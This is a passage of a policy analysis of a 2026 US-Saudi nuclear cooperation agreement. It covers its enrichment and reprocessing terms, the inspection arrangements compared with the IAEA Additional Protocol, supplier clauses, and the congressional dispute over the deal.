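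Reprocessing has attracted less attention than enrichment, although the gold standard bans both. The agreement requires US approval for reprocessing but does not rule it out. The accompanying inspection agreement requires any reprocessing to take place at covered sites, where the extra inspections apply. The two governments therefore provided for the possibility of reprocessing, even though Saudi Arabia has no used fuel.

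### The black box plant

Press reports suggest that if the two governments agreed on enrichment, the plant would be a "black box", closed to Saudi staff. FDD notes that the public text contains no terms for such a plant.

The purpose would be to stop anyone from learning enough to build a second, secret plant. Squassoni's list of what the operators would have to protect includes the design of each centrifuge, such as the rotor's material, wall thickness, speed and bearings, as well as the number of machines and how they are connected. The operators would also have to keep blueprints and operating data from the Saudis.

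Urenco offers a precedent for protecting centrifuges. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands owned the company's technology and moved it into a separate business. The people who operate Urenco's plants in Europe and the United States generally do not have access to the design. The separation is incomplete because a few employees at the American plant and some federal regulators have received classified design information to keep the plant safe. Squassoni adds that no one has tried this arrangement in a country that did not already know how to design centrifuges.

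Saudi Arabia would be such a country. Its nuclear regulator might need technical information to judge whether the plant was safe, and the kingdom would also have to declare the plant to the IAEA. The Arms Control Association warns that information could leak during either process, or even during the joint study, before construction began.

Inspections would also be awkward for Riyadh, which would have to accept that foreign inspectors could see more of a plant on Saudi soil than its own officials could. Plant operators consider centrifuge halls quite revealing, but IAEA inspectors insist on entering them.

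Keeping the centrifuge technology secret would not prevent Saudi Arabia from seizing the plant. The Arms Control Association fears that the kingdom might nationalize it if relations with Washington broke down, or that unrest or a regional war might endanger it. Saudi engineers who had never worked with centrifuges would probably struggle to run the plant at first, which is the best argument for the black box. But they would have the machines to study, and perhaps a stock of enriched uranium. If the plant was by then enriching to 20%, the stock would be a more immediate danger than the machines.

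War could also destroy the plant. Iran attacked Saudi energy sites in 2026, so American operators would need strong air defenses, and Washington would have to decide whether to defend the plant as if it were an American base. The agreement's supporters have not explained how they would handle either issue.

Squassoni argues that a declared plant could also mask signs of secret enrichment work, perhaps done with help from Pakistan or China. A legal plant would give Saudi Arabia an innocent explanation for some of the specialists and equipment that would otherwise look suspicious.

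It is also unclear whose technology the plant would use. Besides the AC-100M, Squassoni mentions a laser method called SILEX, which is not yet commercially available. American enrichment capacity is already limited, and a US ban on Russian reactor fuel will tighten supplies later in the decade. The Arms Control Association points out that sending machines to Saudi Arabia could worsen the American shortage. The United States would therefore have a commercial reason not to export its centrifuges for some years.

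### The reported ten-year clause

The most important limit on Saudi enrichment may not be in the public text. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia will be free after ten years to enrich on its own or with another foreign partner. The Arms Control Association suspects that the details are in one of the confidential side letters. Neither government has published the clause, so any conclusions based on it are provisional.

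Squassoni describes the ten-year restriction as a no-compete clause, because Saudi Arabia could not seek enrichment technology from anyone else during that time. She suggests that the study and the waiting period might add up to 12 years without Saudi enrichment. If the agreement takes effect around early 2027, that would last until about 2039. The kingdom could then enrich without American permission for the remaining 18 years of the agreement.

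That would be a much weaker limit than the full-term ban Perry demanded in 2019. It is closer to the ten-year moratorium Einhorn proposed, but he left open what would happen if the two governments disagreed at the end. This restriction would expire if they disagreed, which favors Riyadh.

Waiting would also do little harm to the Saudi power program. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor takes nearly a decade to build, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. Even if Riyadh ordered one in 2027, it would have little use for domestically made fuel before the late 2030s.

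A binding ten-year wait would still restrict Saudi Arabia more than the published agreement alone, which does not stop the country from enriching uranium without American material or technology.

But it would also put pressure on the people doing the study. If they advised against an American-run plant, Saudi Arabia could eventually build one that Americans did not control. The Arms Control Association presumes that such a plant would fall outside the new inspection arrangement. Supporters of an American plant could then argue for it even if it made no commercial sense, by saying the alternative was worse. If the report is accurate, the American veto that one of the Columbia scholars found in the text will eventually expire.

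### Who may supply the Saudi program

The agreement also contains what the two governments call "an unprecedented commercial provision", in which Saudi Arabia "agrees to partnering with Qualified Suppliers" for its power reactors, reactor fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle. This goes further than the White House statement of November 2025, which described American companies only as "partners of choice".

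A company can qualify if it has or has applied for a license from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or if the Energy Department funds it or has authorized it to operate. The two governments can also add any company they both approve in writing, according to the Arms Control Association.

These rules favor American companies but do not require a supplier to be American. Westinghouse belongs to two Canada-based companies, Cameco and Brookfield, according to The Daily Signal's *US Reaches Nuclear Power Deal With Saudi Arabia*. Urenco's plant in New Mexico operates under an American license, so the European company's US business appears to qualify. The governments could also approve South Korea's KEPCO. It is unclear how the clause affects the four foreign companies that Saudi Arabia had already invited to bid.

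Press reports go further and describe an exclusive arrangement for American companies. Menton notes that the public text gives no details of this and suggests that the side letters may. She wants Congress to ask how long any exclusivity would last and whether it depends on enrichment. The second question matters because, if Saudi Arabia may turn to another enrichment supplier after ten years, its promise to buy American would not cover the most sensitive technology for the full term.

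A scholar at the Center on Global Energy Policy calls exclusivity the agreement's most far-reaching commitment, because it would keep Saudi Arabia from working with China, Russia or Pakistan on less strict terms. It would also place more of the Saudi program under the extra inspections, which apply only to work done under the US agreement. The scholar adds "if implemented", a necessary qualification because the published clause contains a promise to partner with approved suppliers but no promise to use only them.

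Supporters of the 2008 US nuclear agreement with India predicted sales of American reactors, but no American company has sold one there since. Squassoni doubts that the United States could legally hold Saudi Arabia to a commitment to buy reactors, but she thinks the prospect of enrichment would give the Saudis a strong incentive to keep it. In that case the United States would be using its most sensitive nuclear technology to secure a reactor sale. Squassoni puts the value of a handful of reactors at $40 billion to $60 billion and asks whether that is worth the proliferation risk.

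Reactors need fuel for decades, and a Saudi enrichment plant could take some of that business from American companies. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia's Rosatom protects itself by including fuel supply in its reactor contracts. Helping Saudi Arabia make its own fuel was an odd choice if the American aim was mainly commercial.

Riyadh has not publicly awarded a reactor contract. It still has to choose a design, set up an owner for the plant and arrange the financing. It has some reason to be cautious about the American AP1000 reactor, because work on two of them in South Carolina stopped in 2017 after more than $9 billion of spending. Saudi Arabia can therefore benefit from the agreement for years just by having the option to buy, while American companies benefit only once it signs contracts.

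### Has Washington postponed enrichment or accepted it?

The agreement's defenders can argue that it postpones Saudi enrichment indefinitely. Trump has said there will be none, and Wright told reporters that "there's no reason in the near term to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia", noting that the kingdom does not yet have a reactor. *What to Know About the US-Saudi Nuclear Agreement*, published by J Street, an American group that supports a two-state solution, also describes the study as a way to postpone the issue.

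A study done honestly would probably support them, since most countries have concluded that buying enriched uranium is cheaper than making it. Menton finds it hard to imagine, for now, that the study would justify a Saudi plant on commercial or security grounds. Even if it did, the governments would need years to negotiate the terms and build the plant.

Critics argue that the United States has accepted the principle of Saudi enrichment, whatever happens in the next few years. The agreement "establishes a potential future pathway" to enrichment cooperation and sets out conditions for it. Every 123 agreement lets a partner ask for consent to enrich American material, but Menton notes that they do not usually spell out how to get that consent. She considers these concessions gratuitous for a country whose nuclear program has barely begun.

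South Korea is the closest precedent, and it supports the critics. Its 2015 agreement with Washington also created an elaborate procedure for considering enrichment, and successive American officials opposed using it until Trump reversed that position in November 2025. Arms Control Today describes him as bypassing the procedure in what seemed like a few minutes, so it did little to constrain a president who wanted to allow enrichment. The two governments are now negotiating the scope of a South Korean program.

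The Saudi terms go further than the South Korean ones in one respect, because they provide for talks on transferring American enrichment technology. South Korea will not receive that technology, even though it has a large nuclear industry and Saudi Arabia has no power reactors.

A transfer would also conflict with nonbinding rules that the United States promoted. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 countries that coordinate their nuclear exports, agreed that buyers of enrichment technology should have the Additional Protocol in force or, until then, another suitable inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA's board. The United States might claim that the Saudi inspection agreement qualifies as such an arrangement. The Arms Control Association criticizes the State Department's assessment for not addressing the conflict. If the United States makes an exception for Saudi Arabia, Russia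 and China could cite it to justify their own.

Both sides are partly right. Saudi Arabia will almost certainly not enrich uranium under the agreement during Trump's term, and a later president can refuse to allow it, but "indefinitely" is too strong if the ten-year clause exists. The critics are right that Washington has given up the principle that Saudi Arabia should never enrich, since it has now agreed to study how the country might do so. Past administrations discussed a Saudi enrichment plant, but none signed an agreement that provided for one.

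Riyadh did not get everything it wanted either. It had asked for a plant and received a study. The table compares the main terms.

| Issue | Gold standard term | Saudi demand | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment in the kingdom | Banned | No promise to give it up | Uranium under the agreement: only with written US consent after a two-year study. Other uranium: no ban |
| American enrichment technology | None | A US-built plant | No obligation to supply it; talks on a transfer after the study |
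| Enrichment level | None allowed | No public figure | 5% with US technology, or up to 20% after another study |
| Reprocessing | Banned | No promise to give it up | Only with US approval for fuel under the agreement |

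## July 2026: the inspection terms compared with the Additional Protocol

Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Prince Abdulaziz signed the nuclear agreement and a bilateral safeguards agreement that takes the place of the Additional Protocol. The safeguards agreement borrows many of the protocol's procedures but applies them only at "covered sites", the Saudi locations where work under the 123 agreement takes place. Squassoni writes that the arrangement would be unique among modern US nuclear cooperation agreements.

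### What Saudi Arabia must declare and open

Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA a list of covered sites and describe each building where joint work takes place, including its "use, contents and activities". It must also submit a ten-year plan for the fuel cycle and report fuel-cycle research at those sites, the manufacture of nuclear-related equipment connected with the US agreement, its nuclear imports from the United States, and its exports of material the agreement covers. The Arms Control Association, which reviewed the text, says all of this is due within 180 days (presumably from the day the agreement takes effect), with annual updates.

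Any enrichment, conversion, fuel fabrication or reprocessing under the US agreement, and any related research, must take place at a covered site. Saudi Arabia therefore could not lawfully move an American-assisted centrifuge project to a place that inspectors do not visit. But Saudi Arabia draws up the list of covered sites, and Menton wants Congress to find out how the two governments will define the term. Leaving out a plant where Americans worked would be difficult, but it is less clear whether a Saudi laboratory that hired people from such a plant would have to be listed.

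Inspectors may go to any place on a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there. They may take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces to collect tiny particles of uranium. These particles can show whether a plant has enriched beyond its declared level. The IAEA decides how often to use this access, but it must keep visits to "the minimum consistent with the objective of the agreement".

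Menton reports that the agreement promises to reimburse the IAEA but states only that the two governments "may contribute". The later implementing arrangements will have to settle who pays.

The IAEA would carry out the inspections, so its 35-country Board of Governors has to approve them before any nuclear cooperation can begin. Director General Rafael Grossi was still waiting for final details in early September. By November 18 the agency had a text for the board to approve, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*.

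The table compares these terms with the standard text of the Additional Protocol. The procedures are nearly the same, but the coverage is very different.

| Term | Bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| First declaration | Within 180 days | Within 180 days |
| Fuel-cycle plans | Next ten years | Next ten years |
| Notice | 24 hours, or 2 if already on site | 24 hours, or 2 in some cases at declared sites |
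| Equipment manufacture | Only if related to the US agreement | Listed items, including centrifuges, anywhere in the country |
| Mines and mills | Apparently not if Saudi Arabia runs them alone | All |
| Places never declared | Consultation | Access at the IAEA's request |

### What the agreement adds at a known plant

The new terms would make a real difference at an enrichment plant. Under the comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, inspectors on routine visits can see only agreed "strategic points", and they must usually give a week's notice before visiting a plant that enriches uranium to reactor grade.

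A week's delay in giving inspectors access matters at a large enrichment plant. One that could fuel the two planned Saudi reactors would do about 360,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, or nearly 1,000 a day. If its operators started with a stock of 5% fuel, most of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium would already be done. Producing 28 kg, roughly enough for one bomb, would take about 1,600 more SWU, which in theory is less than two days' output. In practice, they would first have to reconnect the centrifuges, which takes longer, and the IAEA's cameras and unannounced visits might catch them. Still, inspectors would have a much better chance of noticing in time if they could reach any room within a day.

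The agreement could also prevent a legal dispute over access. The Washington Institute notes that the IAEA interprets its existing rules as giving inspectors access to every building at a site that will hold nuclear material. Iran has argued that only countries with an Additional Protocol must grant this access. Saudi Arabia could not make the same argument about a covered site, because it has agreed in writing to open the whole site.

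### A suspected centrifuge workshop

Suppose satellite images and purchasing records lead the IAEA to suspect that an undeclared Saudi engineering workshop is making centrifuge rotors, but there is no sign of uranium at the site.

Under the comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kingdom would not have to declare the workshop, because the agreement covers nuclear material and the workshop has none. Inspectors could ask for an explanation. If the answer left them unable to do their job, they could seek a special inspection, but they would need Saudi consent to enter. If the kingdom refused, the board could call for urgent action and eventually report it to the UN Security Council. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, and the dispute went to the Security Council.

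The bilateral agreement would require Saudi Arabia to report the workshop's manufacturing if it supplied a joint US-Saudi plant. Saudi Arabia would not have to declare a purely Saudi workshop under this agreement either. Inspectors could visit covered sites to look for clues, such as missing parts. If that didn't settle the matter, the US and Saudi governments would have to "immediately consult with the Agency" about how to resolve it.

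The Arms Control Association concludes that this clause probably does not require Saudi Arabia to open a site that neither safeguards agreement covers, and FDD states that the IAEA would have no access to undeclared sites. The clause does involve the United States, which could threaten to stop nuclear cooperation. But it applies when a visit to a covered site has failed to answer a question, and the suspicion about the workshop did not arise from such a visit. Inspectors would probably have to rely on a special inspection, as they would without the bilateral agreement.

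With an Additional Protocol in force, Saudi Arabia would have had to declare any centrifuge manufacturing, so hiding the workshop would itself be a breach. The IAEA would normally give the government a chance to explain, then name the workshop and ask to take samples there with 24 hours' notice. The samples would contain no uranium particles from rotors that had never touched uranium, but inspectors could also look around the workshop if sampling did not resolve the question.

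Even under the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia could delay inspections. Iran was applying the protocol in 2020 when it kept inspectors out of two undeclared locations for months. Samples taken after it let them in contained uranium particles. The protocol cannot force a state to admit inspectors, but it makes a refusal much easier for the IAEA board to judge, because the state has already promised access.

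### A mine or mill that Saudi Arabia runs alone

A less obvious gap in the comprehensive safeguards agreement is that it does not let the IAEA audit uranium mines or the mills that turn ore into yellowcake. Full accounting starts only once the uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

The bilateral agreement apparently leaves this unchanged if Saudi Arabia does the mining and milling itself. The ten-year plan might mention a future mine, but inspectors would have no right to visit it. The Arms Control Association adds that the IAEA may not learn about earlier Saudi mining either, so it could be unsure how much uranium the kingdom has.

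Under the Additional Protocol, Saudi Arabia would have to report where its mines and mills are, whether they are operating and how much they can produce each year. Inspectors could visit with a day's notice and compare the reported capacity with what they saw. The protocol does not require a detailed audit of the ore, so they might still miss a small shortfall.

Small shortfalls matter because a bomb needs little uranium compared with what a mill produces. By the earlier enrichment calculation, 28 kg of weapons-grade uranium requires about 6 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 2% of the annual output of a mill producing 300 tonnes a year. To use that uranium in a weapon, Saudi Arabia would also need a conversion plant and centrifuges, and would have to hide both. But an unrecorded stock of yellowcake would let it run them without diverting uranium from an inspected plant, where inspectors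 might notice the loss.

Besides the reported Chinese-built mill, which Riyadh denies, the State Department's assessment mentions reports of "an undeclared nuclear site" near al Uyaynah, on which the kingdom declined to comment. These reports do not prove that Saudi Arabia broke any rule, but they describe the kind of place that inspectors could ask to see under the protocol and apparently could not demand to see under the agreement that replaced it.

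### The administration's defense and Grossi's support

The Trump administration argues that the agreement adds verification where the proliferation risk is greatest. It had told Congress that enrichment and reprocessing were the "most proliferation sensitive" areas of cooperation, and the agreement requires both to take place at covered sites. Wright went further when he signed, promising "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", according to the U.S. Department of Energy.

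The narrower claim rests on a reasonable argument. Saudi Arabia has no enrichment or reprocessing plant, so if it builds its first ones with Americans, the extra inspections will apply to all of its declared sensitive work from the start. Menton therefore thinks the main question is how much of the Saudi program the inspections will cover, and she wants the administration to say whether it expects the program to grow beyond the American agreement.

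Wright's claim about the highest standards is wrong. In a statement on the website of its diplomatic service (EEAS), the European Union calls a comprehensive safeguards agreement together with an Additional Protocol the "current verification standard". Grossi called the protocol the "ideal setup" in September 2026.

Grossi nevertheless supported the Saudi terms. He said the IAEA would have powers over enrichment, conversion and reprocessing "very, very similar" to those in an Additional Protocol, but gave no details (Murphy 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). In November he called the result "very satisfactory" for "the specific agreement we have", but acknowledged that the protocol gives more access.

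Grossi's comparison is accurate for covered sites, as the matching notice periods show, but it does not extend to the rest of the country. He also had an incentive to avoid a quarrel with Washington. The Jerusalem Post points out that he was running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States not to veto him. That is a reason to give the agreement's wording more weight than his praise for it.

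### Diversion and secret plants

Critics object that the agreement is designed for the wrong danger. It would help inspectors catch diversion, the taking of material from a plant they already know about, but they would learn much less about a plant that Saudi Arabia had never declared. The State Department's own assessment, which describes the purpose as "added confidence against the possible diversion of material", supports this reading.

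The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) adds that the new inspections would not cover certain research outside the joint sites. This matters because anyone building a secret centrifuge plant has to do research and make parts long before they need uranium.

In the Altoona Mirror (2026), Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, called the deal "a revolutionary new approach". He was criticizing Washington for being willing, at least in theory, to transfer highly sensitive technology without asking for the strictest inspections available.

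The critics have the better argument about combining a route to enrichment with a gap in inspections. The gap would be easier to accept if the United States were selling only reactors and fuel, since the kingdom would gain little centrifuge knowledge from the deal. But the agreement also provides a route to enrichment, which could give some Saudis experience useful for a secret plant. The bilateral agreement adds inspections at the enrichment plant, but the Additional Protocol would also help inspectors look for a secret one.

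### Argentina, Brazil and India

Argentina and Brazil are the only US nuclear partners without the protocol. Wright had this backwards when he claimed that only two partners had adopted it. FDD counts 51 partner countries with the protocol and two without. Its total of 53 is larger than the number of US agreements, presumably because it counts the members of Euratom separately.

Argentina and Brazil are weak precedents for Saudi Arabia. They concluded their US agreements soon after the IAEA's members finalized the protocol in 1997, before Washington began to require it. The two neighbors, once nuclear rivals, also check each other's nuclear material through a joint agency that works alongside the IAEA. Saudi Arabia has no such arrangement with any country in its region.

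Brazil is the most useful example for Saudi Arabia because it enriches uranium without an Additional Protocol. But Brazil developed its own centrifuges, and the United States has kept urging both Brazil and Argentina to adopt the protocol.

India had no Additional Protocol when it negotiated its agreement with Washington in 2006. It was already a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors had no reason to verify that it was free of weapons work. India later signed a version of the protocol that critics consider weak. Even the most controversial US nuclear agreement of the past twenty years therefore ended with some form of the protocol, which the Saudi agreement does not require.

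### The Nuclear Suppliers Group guideline

The lack of an Additional Protocol could also complicate any US transfer of enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 guideline, a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology should have the protocol in force. Until then, it should be applying "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional accounting arrangement, with the approval of the IAEA's board.

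The guideline requires either the protocol or appropriate safeguards, and it gives a regional arrangement as one example of such safeguards. The Arms Control Association's summary is narrower, listing only the protocol or a regional arrangement. The United States could therefore argue that a bilateral agreement also qualifies once the board has approved it, so the vote in Vienna may affect whether the agreement meets the guideline as well as the start of cooperation.

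The phrase "pending this" is harder for Washington to explain away because it suggests a temporary substitute for a country that is moving toward adopting an Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia has not publicly committed to adopting one, and Grossi said in November only that "perhaps this will be the case in the future".

The guideline applies when a supplier authorizes an export, so signing the 123 agreement did not breach it. A conflict would arise only if Washington approved a transfer after the joint study.

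### Why did Riyadh refuse the protocol?

More than 140 states have an Additional Protocol in force, but Saudi Arabia has refused to join them and has not publicly given a detailed reason. *Key Questions to Prevent Enrichment and Verify Compliance* (Sharp, with Logan Mintz of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) attributes the protocol's omission to "Saudi insistence". The Trump administration reported "sovereignty concerns" to Congress, a phrase that doesn't identify what Riyadh wants to protect. According to the Arms Control Association, the State Department's assessment doesn't adequately explain the refusal either.

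Saudi Arabia's public position was once less firm. While the kingdom was still exempt from most inspections, Grossi said it was discussing the protocol with the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Discuss Safeguards*. When Prince Abdulaziz announced in September 2023 that the kingdom would accept full ordinary inspections, he did not say whether it would also accept the protocol, the Washington Institute noted.

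Squassoni argues that if Saudi Arabia had little interest in nuclear weapons, it would not resist the Additional Protocol, because the protocol would provide the best evidence that its program was peaceful. The argument fits the view that Riyadh wants to keep open the option of building weapons, but it infers a motive from the refusal itself, and governments sometimes resist inspections for other reasons.

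One possible reason for refusing the protocol is military secrecy. The Arms Control Association cites media reports that Saudi Arabia is making ballistic missiles with Chinese help, and the government might not want foreign inspectors asking to enter the factories. No Saudi official has given this reason. It would also be a poor reason for refusing the protocol altogether, because the protocol lets a state shield sensitive equipment and information during a visit.

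Bargaining is at least as plausible an explanation for Saudi Arabia's objection to the Additional Protocol. If Einhorn's sources were right in 2024 that the Saudis would accept the protocol as part of the larger package, their objection was never absolute. By November 2025 Washington had stopped demanding the protocol, so the Saudis no longer had a reason to make that concession.

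## July to December 2026: the dispute in Congress and the demand that Riyadh recognize Israel

### Trump's two added conditions

On July 16, 2026, President Trump approved the nuclear agreement and formally found that it "will not constitute an unreasonable risk" to American security. His administration announced the signing on July 22. The next day he posted on Truth Social that the agreement would be approved but was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining the very respected and successful Abraham Accords", which would mean recognizing Israel. Menton reports that he also ruled out enrichment: "There will be no enrichment of material!"

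Neither statement matched the agreement Trump had approved a week earlier, which does not mention the Abraham Accords and provides for a study that could lead to enrichment in the kingdom with US consent. According to FDD's *Trump Throws Cold Water on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the posts cast doubt on the whole plan for an American-built plant. On July 26 Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, went further than Trump and said that all the enrichment would take place in the United States. Squassoni thinks Trump may have been technically right, because agreements of this kind permit transfers but do not themselves transfer anything, but that Waltz may have overstepped.

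The demand for recognition looks more like a response to critics than part of the bargain with Riyadh. The administration had dropped the link to Israel by May 2025 and had more than a year to restore it to the text. Trump revived it only after the announcement drew complaints from nonproliferation experts, supporters of Israel and some Democrats. He seemed irritated by the backlash, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

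Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu welcomed the demand and called Saudi membership a "historic leap forward" for peace in the region. The Saudi government did not respond publicly. Squassoni predicted on July 30 that it would treat the demand as a bluff and wait. Trump was putting his own deal at risk by holding the agreement back, because if the 90-day review was still unfinished when that Congress ended, it would have to start again in the next one, which might be less friendly to the deal.

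Trump held the agreement back for a month. On August 24 the administration sent it to Congress as signed, without either of his conditions. (AGSI gives the date as July 24, but the Arms Control Association reports that Trump's letter to the Speaker of the House is dated August 24 and that the Congressional Record lists it as received on August 27.) Riyadh had made no public concession in the meantime.

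White House officials insist that Trump's position has not changed and that nuclear cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the accords. AGSI writes that Saudi officials have avoided disputing this and talk instead about the business that American companies stand to gain. They have reason to avoid the question, since accepting the demand would mean abandoning the crown prince's own condition, a clear path to a Palestinian state, and Trump might feel he had to shelve the agreement if they rejected it.

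### The resolutions and the midterms

On September 17, House Democrats introduced a resolution to block the agreement, according to *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026). Democratic Senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced one in the Senate on October 15. They expected a vote after November 29, when the committee's 45 days to act on it would be over, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, 2026).

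Ninety calendar days from August 24 would have ended on November 22, but long adjournments do not count toward the review period. In early October, senators expected to vote before December 13, according to Dunya News' *US senators expect vote after midterms on Trump's nuclear power pact* (2026), and on December 3 AGSI still expected the agreement to take effect later that month. Squassoni gave December 18 as the Senate's target for adjourning. If Trump had held out for a Saudi concession much longer than he did, the review might not have finished in time.

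Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3, but Republicans keep control until January. On December 1 Merkley and Markey told reporters that they expected the Senate to vote on the resolution to block the agreement late that week or early the next. No result had been reported as of December 5. The resolution is unlikely to pass both chambers, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026), and Trump could veto it if it did. The sponsors said they wanted lawmakers to go on record, and promised to keep trying to stop or restrict the agreement once their party takes over.

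Some Republicans had doubts too. Senator John Barrasso warned that the deal could increase proliferation risks in the region. Davenport reports that Senator John Kennedy said he was not comfortable with it, but added, "I don't think it's going to happen, anyway." Kennedy's remark suggests that Trump's demand may have helped the agreement through Congress, because a Republican who expects the dispute over Israel to stop the deal has less reason to vote against a president of their own party.

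### Approve, reject or attach conditions

Merkley and Markey want Saudi Arabia to accept both the gold standard and the Additional Protocol. Merkley's office says the protocol turns IAEA inspectors "from accountants into investigators", which is a fair summary. Markey went too far in October when he accused Trump of "sharing nuclear bomb technology", because the agreement bars the transfer of restricted data, which includes weapon design. The danger is that Saudi Arabia might gain materials, skills or cover for its own weapons program.

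The White House answers that the deal is purely civilian and will benefit American industry and workers. *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (Nephew, 2026) makes a more detailed case. Richard Nephew, a former US official who worked on the Iran negotiations, had argued in July that Congress should probably seek amendments. After reading the text, he thought the deal was much better than press reports had suggested, though he wondered whether the administration had deliberately let low expectations build.

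Nephew was reassured partly because the joint study will cover conversion, the step that turns uranium concentrate into gas for centrifuges. He concludes that Saudi Arabia will not be able to make large amounts of gas that could also feed a secret plant. He notes that conversion work first put Iran on the path to the UN Security Council in 2005. He also argues that Saudi nuclear projects need American consent at so many stages that Washington in effect has a veto over them.

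Both points hold for work done under the agreement, but the published text does not stop Saudi Arabia from building a conversion plant with its own technology or China's. A veto over the whole program would therefore depend on the reported promise to use only approved suppliers. Nephew is still concerned about Saudi cheating and the precedent.

His argument about restricted data is stronger. The Atomic Energy Act allows the government to share such data only under a 123 agreement, and this one forbids it. Americans therefore could not lawfully teach Saudi staff how enrichment works, which gives the black box idea some legal backing. The two governments would apparently have to amend the agreement or negotiate another to share a centrifuge design, and Congress would get a second review.

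Robert Einhorn, the former negotiator who proposed a ten-year moratorium on Saudi enrichment in 2024, takes a position between those of Nephew and the two senators. He said the agreement could help the American nuclear industry and "deny Russia and China a strategically important role", but could increase proliferation risks without "adequate constraints, including on enrichment", according to ZNetwork's *A Deal Without Safeguards*. The title of his October essay for Brookings, *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026), reflects the same position.

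Squassoni suggests several conditions that Congress could attach:

- Saudi recognition of Israel before the agreement takes effect
- completion of the enrichment study before the agreement takes effect
- a certification by the president that the Saudi nuclear sector is free of corruption
- a permanent Saudi promise not to enrich or reprocess.

The permanent promise would probably end the deal, since Riyadh has refused it under four American administrations, including both of Trump's. Waiting for the study would be much easier for the Saudis to accept. It would delay them by about two years, and they have not yet chosen a reactor. Lawmakers could then judge an actual enrichment plan, or the lack of one. The first condition would put Trump's own demand into law, but he left it out of the text he sent Congress.

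The Arms Control Association notes that Congress could also pass a resolution approving the agreement on condition that Saudi Arabia adopt the Additional Protocol. Any of these measures would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Would China or Russia supply enrichment?

Supporters of the agreement argue that if Washington refuses, Saudi Arabia will go to a supplier that asks for less. The law firm Steptoe also expects Riyadh to turn to China or another lenient supplier if the deal collapses. It cites Egypt and Turkey, which balked at an enrichment ban and turned to Russia for their reactors.

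Those cases show that the United States can lose reactor sales by insisting on strict terms. But Russia did not give either country an enrichment plant. Russia and China already have nuclear cooperation arrangements with Saudi Arabia, the Arms Control Association notes, but neither has supplied enrichment technology.

They also have reasons not to. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has a guideline on such transfers, but it is nonbinding and a government on bad terms with Washington might ignore it. The commercial reason is probably stronger, because a supplier that builds a customer an enrichment plant may lose decades of fuel sales. The Arms Control Association argues that if Washington really fears a transfer by a rival, it should strengthen the group's conditions instead of setting an example by getting around them.

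Menton and Squassoni both want Congress to ask the administration what it knows about Russian and Chinese intentions. That is the right question, because proof that either country had offered Saudi Arabia enrichment would greatly strengthen the case for the agreement.

Pakistan is a more worrying alternative. It has its own centrifuges, is not a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and signed a defense pact with Saudi Arabia in 2025. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear weapons programs, thinks an American deal might be better than a Saudi program with a partner like Pakistan. JINSA, a Washington group that supports close US-Israeli security ties, reports his view but considers it too optimistic. It fears the deal could encourage other countries to seek weapons and could break a nonproliferation system already under strain.

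Albright's argument depends on whether the agreement keeps Pakistan out, and the published text does not. Under the reported ten-year clause, Saudi Arabia could turn to a Pakistani supplier in the late 2030s if the joint study did not support an American plant. A ban on other enrichment suppliers for the full 30 years would have answered the concern much better.

### The UAE's clause and other requests for equal terms

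In 2009, Washington promised the United Arab Emirates in writing that it could seek talks on amending its nuclear agreement if another country in the Middle East got better terms.

Merkley's office warns that the UAE "could opt out" of the gold standard and the Additional Protocol. The clause is weaker than that, because any amendment would still need American consent. The protocol is also a separate agreement between the UAE and the IAEA, so amending the UAE's agreement with the US would not cancel it.

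Still, Washington would find it hard to refuse an Emirati request. The UAE already runs power reactors, so it has a better commercial reason to make fuel than Saudi Arabia does. It could ask for the same terms Riyadh got, a joint study and the possibility of enrichment with US consent. If Washington refused, the UAE would be worse off than Saudi Arabia, even though it accepted the American conditions and Saudi Arabia resisted them.

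South Korea is a different case, because Trump opened the way to enrichment there eight months before the Saudi signing. But Seoul could reasonably ask why Saudi Arabia, which has no power reactors, should get talks on a transfer of American enrichment technology when South Korea does not.

Squassoni asks what Washington would tell Turkey if being a good ally is enough. The Council on Foreign Relations asks the same about the next country the United States wants to sell to. The Arms Control Association adds that separate deals with Washington give governments less reason to work on a shared regional fuel supply, which would reduce the need for national enrichment plants.

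Menton gives a reason why the Saudi terms might not spread so easily. The special inspections cover only joint work with Americans, so Washington may not consider them good enough for a country that also buys from other suppliers. This would be a principled reason to refuse Turkey or Egypt, which have Russian reactors, but a less convincing one to refuse the UAE, whose South Korean reactors contain American technology.

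Other governments will probably ask for similar terms. Washington can refuse, but it can no longer say that it does not discuss enrichment with anyone in the Middle East.

### The effect on demands to Iran

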